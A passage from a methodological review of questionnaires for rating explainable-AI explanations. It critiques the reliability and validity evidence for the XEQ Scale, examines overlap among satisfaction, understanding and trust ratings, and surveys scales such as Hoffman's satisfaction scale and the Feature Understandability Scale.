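Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, whereas test–retest reliability shows whether people give the same answers when they rate the same thing again. The XEQ team repeated the CourseAssist part of the pilot with 35 people after four weeks. The recording they rated was the same both times, so any change in the scores must come from the respondents or from chance.

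The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76. With 35 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.87, so the scale's stability could be mediocre or very good.

A Pearson correlation ignores a change that shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If all 35 people had scored exactly ten points lower the second time, the correlation would still be 1. Some forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) count such shifts as error. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) recommends the form that measures absolute agreement between single scores. It also recommends reporting which form was used and giving a confidence interval.

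The XEQ team reports an ICC of 0.86 but doesn't say which form it is. It is very unlikely to be the single-score form, which can barely exceed the Pearson correlation. The figure matches the reliability of an average of two sittings, since the Spearman–Brown formula turns a single-sitting reliability of 0.756 into 2 × 0.756 ÷ 1.756, or 0.86. Users will nearly always administer the scale once, so 0.76 is the better figure for planning a study.

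### Good and poor explanations

A scale for explanations should give good ones higher scores than bad ones. In the XEQ pilot, the good versions averaged a total of 70.96 out of 90 and the poor versions 57.97, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The size of the effect is less certain. The team reports a *d* of 1.76, which would be enormous. It also reports a variance of 104.86 within the groups, whose square root is a standard deviation of 10.24:

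*d* = (70.96 − 57.97) ÷ 10.24 = 1.27

Other published figures suggest an even smaller effect. The *p*-value from the team's *t*-test, 1.13 × 10⁻⁹, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9 with roughly 100 people in each group. The team also trained a simple classifier to guess from the 18 answers which version a person had seen, and it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If *d* were 1.76 and the scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would be right about 81% of the time. If *d* were 0.9, it would be right about 67% of the time. A *d* of around 1, which is still a large effect, therefore seems more plausible than 1.76.

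The poor versions averaged 57.97 in total, or 3.22 per item, which is slightly better than neutral, even though the team had designed them to be bad. Someone who tested only one system and got 58 might easily conclude that its explanations were acceptable. The poor versions also had both worse explanations and a worse flow, so the scores may partly reflect the flow.

The XEQ team presents this result as discriminant validity, but Boateng and colleagues would call it differentiation between known groups, which is a different kind of evidence. Almost any favourable question would have passed the same test, because people who watched a good chatbot would presumably also have rated it more likeable and modern than people who watched a bad one rated theirs.

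### Telling the scale apart from other scales

Discriminant validity usually means that a scale measures something that scales of other constructs don't. To show it, researchers have to give the same people both the new scale and a scale of another construct. They also look for convergent validity, which is a high correlation with other measures of the same construct, and check whether scores are related to outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as whether an applicant can say what would have changed the decision.

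The XEQ pilot included no other scale because, according to the team, no existing scale measured the quality of a whole XAI experience. The team ruled out the closest one, the System Causability Scale, because its items had gone into the original pool. A correlation between two questionnaires that share questions would indeed be weak evidence of convergence. But these reasons don't apply to discriminant validity, which is best tested against a scale that measures something else. Adding the ten SUS items would have taken a few minutes and shown whether the XEQ Scale measures anything beyond a general opinion of the system.

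Random error makes any two scales look more different than they are, so researchers correct the correlation for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

If XEQ and SUS totals had correlated at 0.80, with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.91, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.86, and it would be hard to argue that the two scales measure different things.

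Researchers disagree about how high a correlation between constructs is too high, and *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) reviews the competing criteria. One of two especially common criteria, Fornell–Larcker, uses the average variance extracted (AVE), which is the average of the squared loadings of a construct's items. A construct passes if its AVE is larger than its squared correlation with every other construct, which means that it shares more variance with its own items than with any other construct. Squaring and averaging the 18 published XEQ loadings gives an AVE of 0.56. Its square root is 0.75, so a construct with this AVE would pass only if its correlation with each of the others were below 0.75.

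The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) works directly with the correlations between items:

HTMT = average correlation between items of different constructs ÷ √(average correlation within one × average correlation within the other)

Researchers usually want HTMT below 0.85 or 0.90. In XEQ's case, if the single factor explained all the correlations among the learning and utility items, the published loadings would imply average correlations of 0.45 among the learning items, 0.59 among the utility items and 0.51 between the two sets. HTMT would then be 0.51 ÷ √(0.45 × 0.59), or about 1, so the two dimensions would be indistinguishable. The real value may be lower, but calculating it requires the correlations between items, which the XEQ team doesn't report. HTMT can also be biased when some items load much more strongly than others, and a newer version, HTMT2, reduces that bias.

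Many other scales have similar gaps. *Scale development*, a review of the limitations that scale developers report in their own work, found that 64% of studies had a homogeneous or convenience sample and 20% lacked a more robust demonstration of validity or reliability.

### A sample of designs as well as people

All the reliability figures so far measure how well a scale distinguishes between people, which is what a depression questionnaire needs to do. An explanation scale mainly has to distinguish between explanations. *The Designometric Perspective and the Psychometric Fallacy* (2025) argues that developers of user-experience scales routinely confuse these two tasks. Its simulation shows that a scale can look highly reliable by the usual methods and still be effectively useless for ranking designs.

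If some respondents like all software and others dislike all of it, each respondent's answers will be similar across items. Alpha will then be high, even if every design gets the same average score.

The remedy is to average each item over the respondents, so that each design becomes one row of data, and then analyse the rows. The XEQ pilot had two versions of each of two applications, which gives four rows, too few to work out how 18 items relate to one another. The pilot does show that the scale can separate a good design from a deliberately poor one, but designers more often have to choose between two decent ones.

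The XEQ team plans to collect ratings of more than 100 real systems and to sort new systems into five grades, from the top 10% to the bottom quarter. Those ratings would finally cover enough designs to test the scale properly, but the team would need to do this before publishing the grades. It also plans pilots with two medical systems, which would help show whether the scores mean the same thing for doctors as for students.

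### What it costs

The XEQ team used 13 experts (15 to 20 minutes each), about 200 pilot participants, and 35 people for the retest. Following the guides more closely would add perhaps ten cognitive interviews, in two or three rounds with revisions between rounds, and another 200 people for the confirmatory analysis. The total would be at least 420 people, some of whom would have to come back a month later. Twelve average-sized studies from Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' healthcare review would need about as many.

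The rounds also have to happen in order, because there is no point in surveying 200 people about items that the interviews will change. Stefana and colleagues say that planning alone can take up to a year. Boateng and colleagues accept that limits on money, time and participants' patience will force most teams to cut something, but they decline to say which steps matter most, since that depends on what the scale is for. For a scale that will rank systems, the largest expense is probably building the benchmark, which the XEQ team still has to do. Even with only 20 respondents per system, a benchmark of 100 systems needs 2,000 completed questionnaires.

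## Whether satisfaction, understanding, usefulness and transparency are separate constructs

Researchers often measure satisfaction, understanding, usefulness and transparency with a separate short scale for each and report four results. Reporting them separately only makes sense if respondents treat them as four different properties. But researchers define the four in overlapping ways, and in three studies that looked at how such ratings relate, most of the ratings rose and fell together.

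### Similar questions under different names

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* lists 30 properties that researchers asked users about and notes that some partly overlap. The overlap is clearest in the survey items. The items below come from four sources: *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)*; *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), a survey about recommender systems; *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a user study that includes its satisfaction scale; and Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues' 2026 study of fake product reviews, in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*.

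| Item | Its label | Similar item | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand why the [system's] recommendations were made to me" (Tsai and colleagues, in the *Overview*) | Transparency | "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" (Buçinca and colleagues, in the *Overview*) | Understanding |
| "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works" (*Explaining AI Without Code*) | Satisfaction | "I understand the algorithm" (Cheng and colleagues, in the *Overview*) | Understanding |
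| "This explanation helps me decide if this movie is right for my current mood" (*Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI*) | Satisfaction | "The explanation helped me make a better decision" (Naveed and colleagues) | Decision support |

In the first pair, "why" and "how" could mean different things. Rader and colleagues use "why" for the goals behind a system rather than the way it works, but probably few respondents would notice the difference.

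Satisfaction is the least settled of the four constructs. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system or process being explained. The *Overview* therefore classifies it under understandability. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* interprets the same definition much more broadly, as covering all 11 explanation qualities it lists and some opinions about the AI system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) treats satisfaction as the goal of explanations and understanding as a separate matter that researchers can test.

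The satisfaction scale in *Explaining AI Without Code* fits the broad reading better. Of its eight items, one is about understanding, one about satisfaction, and two about detail and completeness. The other four cover how to use the model, whether the explanations are useful for the intended goals, how accurate the model is, and when to trust it.

A researcher who uses this scale and adds separate items on understanding, usefulness and trust asks some questions twice. Suppose the answers to the scale's eight items were unrelated and varied equally, and respondents answered the repeated question about understanding the same way both times. The satisfaction score would still correlate with understanding at 1 ÷ √8, or about 0.35, because the understanding item is one of the eight added together to produce that score.

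The same label can also cover different properties. Tsai and colleagues counted "I will use this app again" towards satisfaction, although a researcher using UTAUT would call it intention to use. Trust usually means trust in an AI system, but in one of the studies below it means believing that a piece of advice would work.

### Fifty-two items about a search engine

Chen and Eickhoff (2024), in *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing*, looked for the properties people distinguish when they judge how explainable a search engine is. They took 26 aspects of explainability from 14 papers, including faithfulness, informativeness and algorithmic transparency, and wrote one favourable and one unfavourable item for each. Crowdworkers tried a mock search engine, then saw one of three interfaces and rated it on all 52 items from 1 to 7. One had bars showing how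 much each search word affected a result's position, another gave percentages for relevance and confidence, and the third gave no explanation.

The researchers discarded 81 of 540 responses as careless. They used 200 of the remaining 459 to explore how the items grouped together, then tested that grouping on the other 259. This is a better test than the XEQ team's, which reused the same answers.

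Eight of the 26 aspects were dropped. Chen and Eickhoff removed five (immediacy, efficiency, criticism, completeness and explanation fairness) before the analysis because people had answered the items for them inconsistently. Model fairness, accuracy and compositionality (the structure of the results page) were then dropped because both items for each failed the statistical rules for keeping items. Chen and Eickhoff conclude that users discount these three. But an item can also fail such rules because it is badly worded, or because none of the interfaces gave people a basis for answering it, which seems likely for model fairness.

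The 19 surviving items formed two factors, which Chen and Eickhoff called "utility" (seven items, all favourable) and "roadblocks" (12 items, all unfavourable). In the second group of respondents, two factors fitted better than one, with a CFI of 0.968 against 0.937 and an RMSEA of 0.068 against 0.089. A parallel analysis of the first group had suggested a single factor.

Answering habits, such as a tendency to agree with any item, could produce this split even if people had only one opinion of the search engine. Suppose favourable items load 0.7 on that opinion, unfavourable items load −0.7, and every item loads 0.4 on the tendency to agree. Two favourable items then correlate at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, as do two unfavourable ones, but a favourable and an unfavourable item correlate at only −0.49 + 0.16 = −0.33. A factor analysis would produce two factors, one for each direction of wording.

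Only one aspect, trustworthiness, kept both its items, so it offers the most direct check. "I trust that the results are ordered correctly" loads on utility at 0.75, while its negation, "I do not trust that the results are ordered correctly", loads on roadblocks at 0.64. The two items seem to differ only in wording.

The two groups also differ in content. Most of the unfavourable items are about not understanding how the search engine ordered its results, while most of the favourable ones are about whether the results are good and the system is worth using. The factors could therefore partly reflect understanding and usefulness, but wording and content vary together, so their effects can't be separated in these data.

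The study also could not have shown that all 26 aspects are separate, because each aspect had only two items and researchers usually want at least three per factor.

### Six constructs in a study of fake reviews

Naveed and colleagues compared two ways of explaining why an AI had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One was a short explanation in everyday language, written by a language model, and the other highlighted words in the review. The 166 online participants who passed attention checks each compared the two explanations for six reviews. They answered 13 items adapted from earlier work, on a five-point scale from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting". The items covered understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load.

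Each scale looked sound by itself, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71 to 0.88 and an average variance extracted of 0.59 to 0.79 (the usual minimum is 0.50). But Naveed and colleagues found a problem when they compared the scales with one another.

| Pair of constructs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and understandability | 0.99 |
| Trust and understandability | 0.97 |
| Trust and decision support | 0.96 |
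| Satisfaction and trust | 0.95 |
| Persuasiveness and understandability | 0.87 |
| Cognitive load and satisfaction | 0.35 |

The five constructs other than cognitive load all correlated with one another at 0.87 or above. All ten pairs failed the Fornell–Larcker criterion and exceeded the stricter HTMT limit of 0.85.

Naveed and colleagues kept the six constructs anyway, because the scales were reliable and had good convergent validity, and because earlier research treats the constructs as conceptually distinct and useful for designing explanations. The first reason is weak, since splitting a good satisfaction scale in half would also produce two reliable scales. The second is a good reason to look for differences between the constructs, but it isn't evidence that these participants distinguished them. Naveed and colleagues accept that the differences are provisional and call for scales that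 overlap less.

The correlation of 0.99 doesn't prove that satisfaction and understanding are the same construct either. The two explanations differed in almost everything, including length, layout and whether they gave reasons. Participants never saw an explanation that was clear but disappointing, so they had little reason to rate satisfaction and understanding differently.

Cognitive load may look more distinct than it is. Its two items were the only ones worded unfavourably, such as "I had to put more effort into making sense of the explanation". A participant who found the highlighting more effortful had to report this by choosing which explanation was "better". Some people may well have picked the wrong end of the scale, probably for both items. That would lower the correlation with the other constructs without making the scale less reliable.

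### Predicting satisfaction from seven other ratings

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a person to get a different result. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) prepared 30 of these explanations and recruited 206 people to rate each one on eight properties. One explanation was that a 31-year-old woman would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

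The researchers deliberately varied most of the properties. They made some explanations infeasible by recommending a change of age, for example, and others inconsistent by changing hours of study and average grade in conflicting directions. They kept the phrasing of every explanation as clear as possible so people could judge everything else.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, then used regression to predict satisfaction from the other seven ratings. They had 5,880 sets of ratings from the 196 people who passed their checks. The coefficients are in rating points, with satisfaction rated from 1 to 6.

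| Rating | All seven ratings | Without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Variance explained | 76% | 58% |

Domnich and colleagues conclude that feasibility and trust matter most for satisfaction, but the wording of the items makes this less informative than it sounds. The satisfaction item was "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and the trust item was "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome". Someone who doubts that the changes would work can hardly agree that the scenario effectively explains how to reach the outcome, so trust was bound to predict satisfaction.

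The second column shows how much the ratings overlap. When feasibility and trust are removed, consistency appears to matter more than four times as much, and fairness goes from statistically insignificant to significant, even though participants' ratings are the same. A researcher who had measured only five properties would have reached a different conclusion about what makes people satisfied.

In a factor analysis of the seven ratings, feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness all loaded mainly on the first factor, at 0.63 to 0.79. Domnich and colleagues take this to mean that people mostly form one overall judgment of an explanation. Understandability was the main rating on a separate factor, with a loading of 0.92, but in the fake-review study it was almost indistinguishable from satisfaction.

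The items explain much of that contrast. To measure understandability, Domnich and colleagues asked only whether people had understood the phrasing, which was always clear. Across the 30 explanations, average satisfaction went as low as 1.4 out of 6, but average understandability never fell below 3.92, so people reported understanding even the explanations they found very unsatisfying.

### Why the ratings rise and fall together

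The correlations may be high because people form a general impression of an explanation and answer every question from it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Naveed and colleagues mention this possibility. One of their understandability items was about whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. They had designed the everyday-language accounts to match how shoppers reason about reviews, not to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and participants could not check the difference. Favourable answers to that item may have come from liking the account as a whole. But a general impression can't be the only influence on ratings, because the terrible advice did not also get terrible marks for phrasing.

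The properties could also be distinct but causally linked. An applicant who understands why the bank refused a loan may therefore be more satisfied with the explanation and find it more useful. Two properties can correlate highly and still be different, like the size and price of flats. A causal link could plausibly produce a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7, but at 0.99, understanding would have to account for 98% of the variation in satisfaction, leaving 2% for tone, length, layout and everything else.

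A third possibility is common-method bias, from a habit of agreeing or a wish to answer consistently. In the study by Domnich and colleagues, participants gave 240 ratings in an average of 42 minutes, always with the eight properties in the same order. That is about ten seconds per rating, including the time to read the explanations. Participants who got tired could easily repeat their previous answer.

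Finally, the properties may occur together in the explanations themselves. For example, advice to become younger is infeasible and relies on a sensitive characteristic, so a careful rater should mark it down for both feasibility and fairness. With enough explanations like this, the two ratings will correlate even if everyone judges each property separately.

These causes can all operate at once, and a correlation from a single survey doesn't show how much each contributes.

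### Changing one property at a time

An experiment can better test whether these constructs are separate by changing one property while keeping another fixed. Suppose a bank sends each rejected applicant one of four letters at random, which include a reason, a next step, both or neither. The reason is that a short credit history counted most against the applicant, and the next step is that the applicant can ask for a human review within 30 days. The reason should help applicants understand the decision, but they can't do much about a short credit history. The next step is useful but doesn't explain anything about how the model works.

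Applicants then rate their understanding of the decision and the usefulness of the letter. With invented numbers, adding each sentence might raise the average ratings by this many points:

| If ratings reflect... | Reason: understanding | Reason: usefulness | Next step: understanding | Next step: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general impression | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two unconnected properties | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
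| Understanding that makes letters seem more useful | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The most informative result is the effect of the next step, the sentence about human review, on ratings of understanding. That sentence explains nothing, so if it raises those ratings, people's opinion of the letter is affecting their answers about understanding.

A habit of agreeing with survey items can't produce these effects, because random assignment spreads people with this habit evenly across the four letters. A wish to give consistent answers still could. To check, the bank could ask some applicants only about understanding and others only about usefulness. If the spillover disappears, it came from answering both sets of questions together, and if it remains, it came from the impression the letter made.

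In the credit-limit study by Xuan and colleagues, the chatbot significantly changed ratings of a chart's detail but not of its ease of understanding. This is slight evidence that people can rate some qualities separately. It is weaker than evidence from a test designed for the purpose, because the study could have missed a real difference in ease of understanding.

### Several significant effects, or one

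Studies often report parallel effects on several scales. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who saw counterfactual explanations rated their satisfaction higher than people who saw causal ones (27.83 against 22.79), and trust ratings followed a similar pattern. In the loan game that Sunny ran, average trust and average explainability were within 0.17 points of each other in all four conditions. Such results could equally reflect two separate benefits or one benefit measured twice.

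The fake-review study found a significant preference for everyday language on all six constructs, from 1.33 for satisfaction to 0.83 for cognitive load, where 2 is the strongest possible preference. Naveed and colleagues corrected for running six tests, which guards against chance findings but doesn't prevent one preference from being counted several times. The five constructs other than cognitive load had an average correlation of 0.93, so one combined score would account for about (1 + 4 × 0.93) ÷ 5, or 94%, of the variation in all five, leaving aside random error.

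Claims that an explanation improves one property more than another are even less secure. When two scores vary about equally, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation)

Satisfaction and understandability had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.88. Random error lowers a correlation of 0.99 between the constructs to about 0.86 between the scores. The difference between the two scores then has a reliability of about 0.06, so it is nearly all noise, and the slightly higher score for satisfaction (1.33) than for understandability (1.31) is not meaningful. The difference between satisfaction and cognitive load has a reliability of about 0.8 by the same calculation, which is good enough to study if the unfavourable wording isn't what causes the difference.

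A team with several short scales should therefore check the correlations between them before interpreting separate effects. If the scales can't be told apart, the team can combine them into one score, preferably under a rule it wrote down before collecting the data. If the team's main claim is that an explanation raised understanding but not satisfaction, it has to test the difference between those two effects directly, because two effects of almost the same size can easily produce one significant and one nonsignificant result.

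## Questionnaires built for explanations and the evidence behind them

When ratings of satisfaction, understanding and usefulness overlap so much, a researcher has good reason to use one tested scale instead of writing several short ones. Research teams have published about ten scales for this purpose since 2018. People rate an explanation in some of them, the whole system in others, and a single input to the model in one, so scales with similar names can measure different things.

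### Hoffman's checklist and satisfaction scale

Robert Hoffman's group developed the best known instruments and first described them in 2018. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) presents them alongside measures of users' mental models (their ideas of how a system works), curiosity, trust, and joint performance with the AI.

Two of the instruments are about the explanation itself. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach describe the Explanation Goodness Checklist as a tool for researchers or experts in the field, who answer yes-or-no questions about whether an explanation is, for example, understandable, complete or trustworthy. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale builds on the checklist, but users fill it in, with five answer options per item.

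Slides by Hoffman (2019) list criteria for a good explanation from the literature, starting with fidelity, which means that the explanation is true to the system. The slides list different topics for users: whether the explanation is understandable, satisfying, free of irrelevant details and useful, and whether it instils trust. It makes sense to leave fidelity to experts, because a bank's data scientists can check whether a short credit history counted most against an applicant, whereas the applicant can only judge whether the reason sounds plausible.

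Experts are also more practical when there are many explanations to check. According to *Position* (2020), a short paper on describing explanations with templates, satisfaction methods work for one explanation or a few, but larger-scale evaluation needs better methods for assessing goodness. For example, a bank that sends 10,000 different explanations a year can't have customers rate each one.

The satisfaction scale usually has eight items, although *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* counts nine. The ninth may be about irrelevant details, which Hoffman's slides mention but the eight-item scale in *Explaining AI Without Code* does not, though the two otherwise cover much the same topics. If so, the two studies that seemed to have dropped an item may have used a different version.

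The scale has a reputation as the only validated instrument for satisfaction with explanations, based largely on its developers' work. Hoffman and colleagues combined measures from earlier research, tailored them to XAI and ran their own psychometric evaluations. Developers normally do the first tests, and most XAI questionnaires have less evidence behind them. But being the only validated instrument is not much of a distinction, because Mangold and colleagues found few validated questionnaires about explanations.

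As with the XEQ Scale, researchers need evidence from other scales completed by the same people to claim that an explanation raised satisfaction specifically, rather than just people's general opinion.

Another objection, from Hein and colleagues, is that the satisfaction scale covers completeness even though people don't always want a complete explanation. A loan applicant may be happy with the main reason for a refusal and not want to see the other ten factors. If the applicant reports that the explanation is incomplete, the satisfaction score falls.

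Researchers can't use the scale to compare having an explanation with having none, because people who saw no explanation have nothing to rate. The explainability items in Sunny's loan game have the same limitation.

### A survey for people who work with agents

Silva and colleagues published a 30-item survey in 2022 for people who receive suggestions and explanations from an AI agent, such as a robot or a virtual assistant. The items cover transparency, usability and simulatability, which is how well people can predict what the agent would do. In a study with 286 participants, scores were related to measures of trust and performance.

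The link with performance is valuable because few scales in this field have one. The meaning of an overall score is less clear, since an agent could be pleasant to use but hard to predict. Thirty items also take a while to answer, especially if participants rate several agents. Silva and colleagues proposed a 14-item version, but according to Hein and colleagues, it still needed validation.

### Feeling able to follow the system

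Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, took their construct from research on pilots and other operators of automated systems. Operators have situation awareness when they perceive what is happening, understand it and can predict what will happen next. Subjective information processing awareness is the feeling of being able to perceive, understand and predict the information that a system processes.

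The scale has six items, two each on transparency, understandability and predictability. In the German version, for example, people rate whether it was clear which information the system collected and whether they could foresee the result. All the items are about the system, so people who saw no explanation can answer them too. Researchers may adapt the instructions to their system, but Schrills and colleagues want the items kept unchanged.

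Two studies tested the scale, the first with 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and the second with 230 Spotify users, who first had the service create a radio station from a song they chose. Reliability was 0.93 in the first study and 0.91 in the second. Scores correlated with trust in both studies, at 0.53 and 0.30, but with usefulness only in the first, at 0.35.

The Spotify users also completed a plain-language version of the scale. It was no quicker to answer, and people didn't find it any better. The two versions correlated at only 0.52, or about 0.58 after correcting for random error, which is low for scales meant to measure the same thing. The original correlated more strongly with a separate questionnaire about the transparency of recommendations (0.62) than with the plain version. Schrills and colleagues suspect that the plain version led people to rate themselves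 rather than the system, because more of its items start with "I". Consistent with this, people who enjoy dealing with technology scored higher on the plain version.

Neither study varied the system or its explanations, so these data don't show whether a better explanation raises the score. Schrills and colleagues also report no factor analysis here, so support for the three-part structure comes from theory and earlier work.

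### Feeling able to predict the system

That scale has only two items on predictability. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire devoted to it, which measures how well people feel they can predict a system's behaviour.

Schuff and colleagues borrow the terms epistemic and aleatory from uncertainty theory for two reasons a user might feel unable to predict an AI system. A loan officer who has seen only five of the bank AI's recommendations may have epistemic doubt, which seeing more would help resolve. If the AI has treated identical applications differently, the doubt is aleatory, and no number of examples would be enough to resolve it. Two of the questionnaire's six items concern having seen enough, two concern consistency and reasons, and two, including "The system behaves in a predictable manner," concern the overall result.

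To develop the questionnaire, Schuff and colleagues first asked 40 crowdworkers what understanding or predicting an AI meant to them. Six experts then reviewed a pool of 60 candidate items, and another 25 crowdworkers answered the remaining items, put them in their own words and explained their answers. Some of these crowdworkers said they felt neutral but had marked 5 on the seven-point scale, where neutral is 4. A statistical analysis would probably have missed this mistake, because the people who made it may have done so consistently. Schuff and colleagues then gave every point on the scale a verbal label.

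Next, 200 people saw an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Differences between versions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and the scale distinguished between the versions in six of the ten possible pairs. This experiment varied the property named in the scale's title, whereas the XEQ pilot compared good explanations with poor ones.

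Reliability was 0.96, and the six items had an average correlation of 0.80, well above the 0.30 to 0.50 that Stefana and colleagues recommend, so the items may be repetitive. A single factor fitted the answers well (RMSEA 0.045), and the three pairs of items correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. People therefore seem to have one feeling of predictability, whatever its sources. For this reason, Schuff and colleagues recommend using the overall average, but they keep the separate scores for cases where the sources of doubt should differ. They used the same 200 people to choose the final six items and to test the structure, which makes a good fit more likely.

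Another 200 people rated a system that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Their predictability scores correlated at 0.86 with their scores on the information processing awareness scale. Correcting for random error raises this to about 0.92, assuming that scale was as reliable as it had been with the Spotify users. Correlations this high make the two scales very hard to tell apart. However, only the predictability scores were related to how well people predicted the system's output, which is some evidence that the narrower predictability scale adds information.

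In the second study, making the system more random didn't lower the predictability scores, although inconsistency was one of the things Schuff and colleagues had varied among the shape classifiers. People may not have noticed the randomness in 20 short reviews. If so, the scale may have measured their feelings correctly, but a designer couldn't have used it to discover that the system was erratic.

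### Rating the inputs before there is an explanation

All of the scales so far require a system or an explanation to rate. Acting on a low score at that stage can take a lot of work, and the score may not show what to change. Rossberg and colleagues start earlier, with the features, which are the columns in the table of data that a model learns from. Explanations of such models usually name a few features. If a bank tells applicants that their "character" was too low, rewording the rest of the sentence won't help those who don't know what the bank means by "character".

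The Feature Understandability Scale measures how well people feel they understand what a feature means and why it might be related to the outcome. People rate each feature separately, using eight items for numerical features such as debt and nine for categorical ones such as type of degree. The designer averages the ratings for each feature and can then favour features with high scores when building the model. The model's explanations should then contain fewer terms that people find unclear.

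Rossberg and colleagues held six expert interviews, two small focus groups and a pilot with 89 people, then recruited 1,440 people online. Each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The researchers used half of the participants' ratings to find the structure of the scale and the other half to test it, which the XEQ team didn't do.

The items formed two groups in both versions, one about the feature's meaning and measurement, with items such as "I know what this feature measures," and the other about its relation to the outcome. Reliability ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 in the second half of the sample. Two factors fitted much better than one, with an RMSEA of 0.092 against 0.320 for numerical features and 0.079 against 0.211 for categorical ones. The 0.092 is above the usual threshold, but the other fit indices were good. All the items are worded favourably, so the direction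 of the wording can't have produced the two factors, as it could have in Chen and Eickhoff's study of search engines.

The second group of items is harder to accept as a measure of understanding. Its three items cover whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important, and whether its influence is fair. Everyone understands marital status, but many people would object to a bank using it. Suppose an applicant gives it 5 on all six items about meaning and 1 on the three about the outcome. The average is (30 + 3) ÷ 9, or 3.67. Now suppose the applicant only half understands a feature called "customer segment" but considers it reasonable to use, and gives it 3 on each of the six items and 5 on the other three. The average is (18 + 15) ÷ 9, which is also 3.67.

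A focus-group participant suggested covering fairness and bias. Rossberg and colleagues declined because fairness isn't part of understanding, but the final scale oddly includes an item on fairness.

The mixture matters most if designers use the scores after training. Rossberg and colleagues mention the option of leaving the model unchanged and omitting low-scoring features from its explanations, but they warn that this would make the explanations less authentic. With this scale, the omitted features could include those that people consider unfair. Reporting the two groups of items separately would be safer, and the factor analysis supports this separation.

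The evidence also covers too few features to show how reliably the scale ranks them, which is what it is meant to do. Averaging the answers over respondents leaves only five numerical features and four categorical ones. No one checked whether people who said they knew what a credit score measures could explain it.

### From feature scores to better explanations

Two later studies used the scores with the same two datasets, one about phone customers who might switch provider and one about people who might be smokers. In *Improving Explanations*, a proof of concept, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) had 54 people rate the features. They then took the ten features that best predicted the outcome and built models with the five that people understood best. For comparison, they built models with the five most informative features, regardless of how well people understood them. Three of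 the four models with understandable features were 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate on new cases, and one was slightly more accurate.

Among the medical features, people gave the worst score to hearing in the left ear, even though it sounds easier than the names of liver enzymes. Rossberg and colleagues think people didn't know how the hearing values were measured. In the later study, with new raters, hearing in the right ear also scored relatively low. A designer relying on common sense would probably not have expected these low scores.

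That later study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), did show the explanations to people. About 30 people had rated each feature. For the smoking data, the feature selection procedure replaced a liver enzyme and a kidney measure with age and weight. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on both datasets.

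Sixty participants saw pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone customers and 200 of 300 for the smokers. This is good evidence for the Feature Understandability Scale, because one group's ratings of single features predicted which whole explanations a different group found clearer.

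When another 59 people rated explanations one at a time, the advantage almost disappeared. On a total score from 10 to 50, the version with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for phone customers and 0.08 points higher for smokers, and neither difference was statistically significant.

These ratings came from an adapted version of a questionnaire that Vilone and Longo published in 2023 to evaluate explanations from XAI methods, particularly rule-based ones. It has 12 items, including one on whether people needed outside help, such as books or an internet search, to understand the method. Rossberg and colleagues dropped two items that didn't suit their explanations, one about surprising rules and one about whether the method included only the most relevant variables. Rossberg and colleagues, who include Longo, describe the questionnaire they used as not psychometrically validated.

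In their study's smoking data, stable differences between participants accounted for 80% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for the type of explanation. Some people gave higher ratings than others throughout. The particular case being explained accounted for about 1%. The explanations all followed the same template, so they differed little, but participants could tell them apart when they saw two together.

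The small sample only partly explains the weak result. For phone customers, the data are compatible with an advantage of up to 2.5 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But for smokers, the data rule out an advantage of much more than one point. Either the preference is real but slight, or the questionnaire isn't sensitive enough to detect it. A designer choosing between two similar explanations may learn more by showing people both.

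### How much transparency people want

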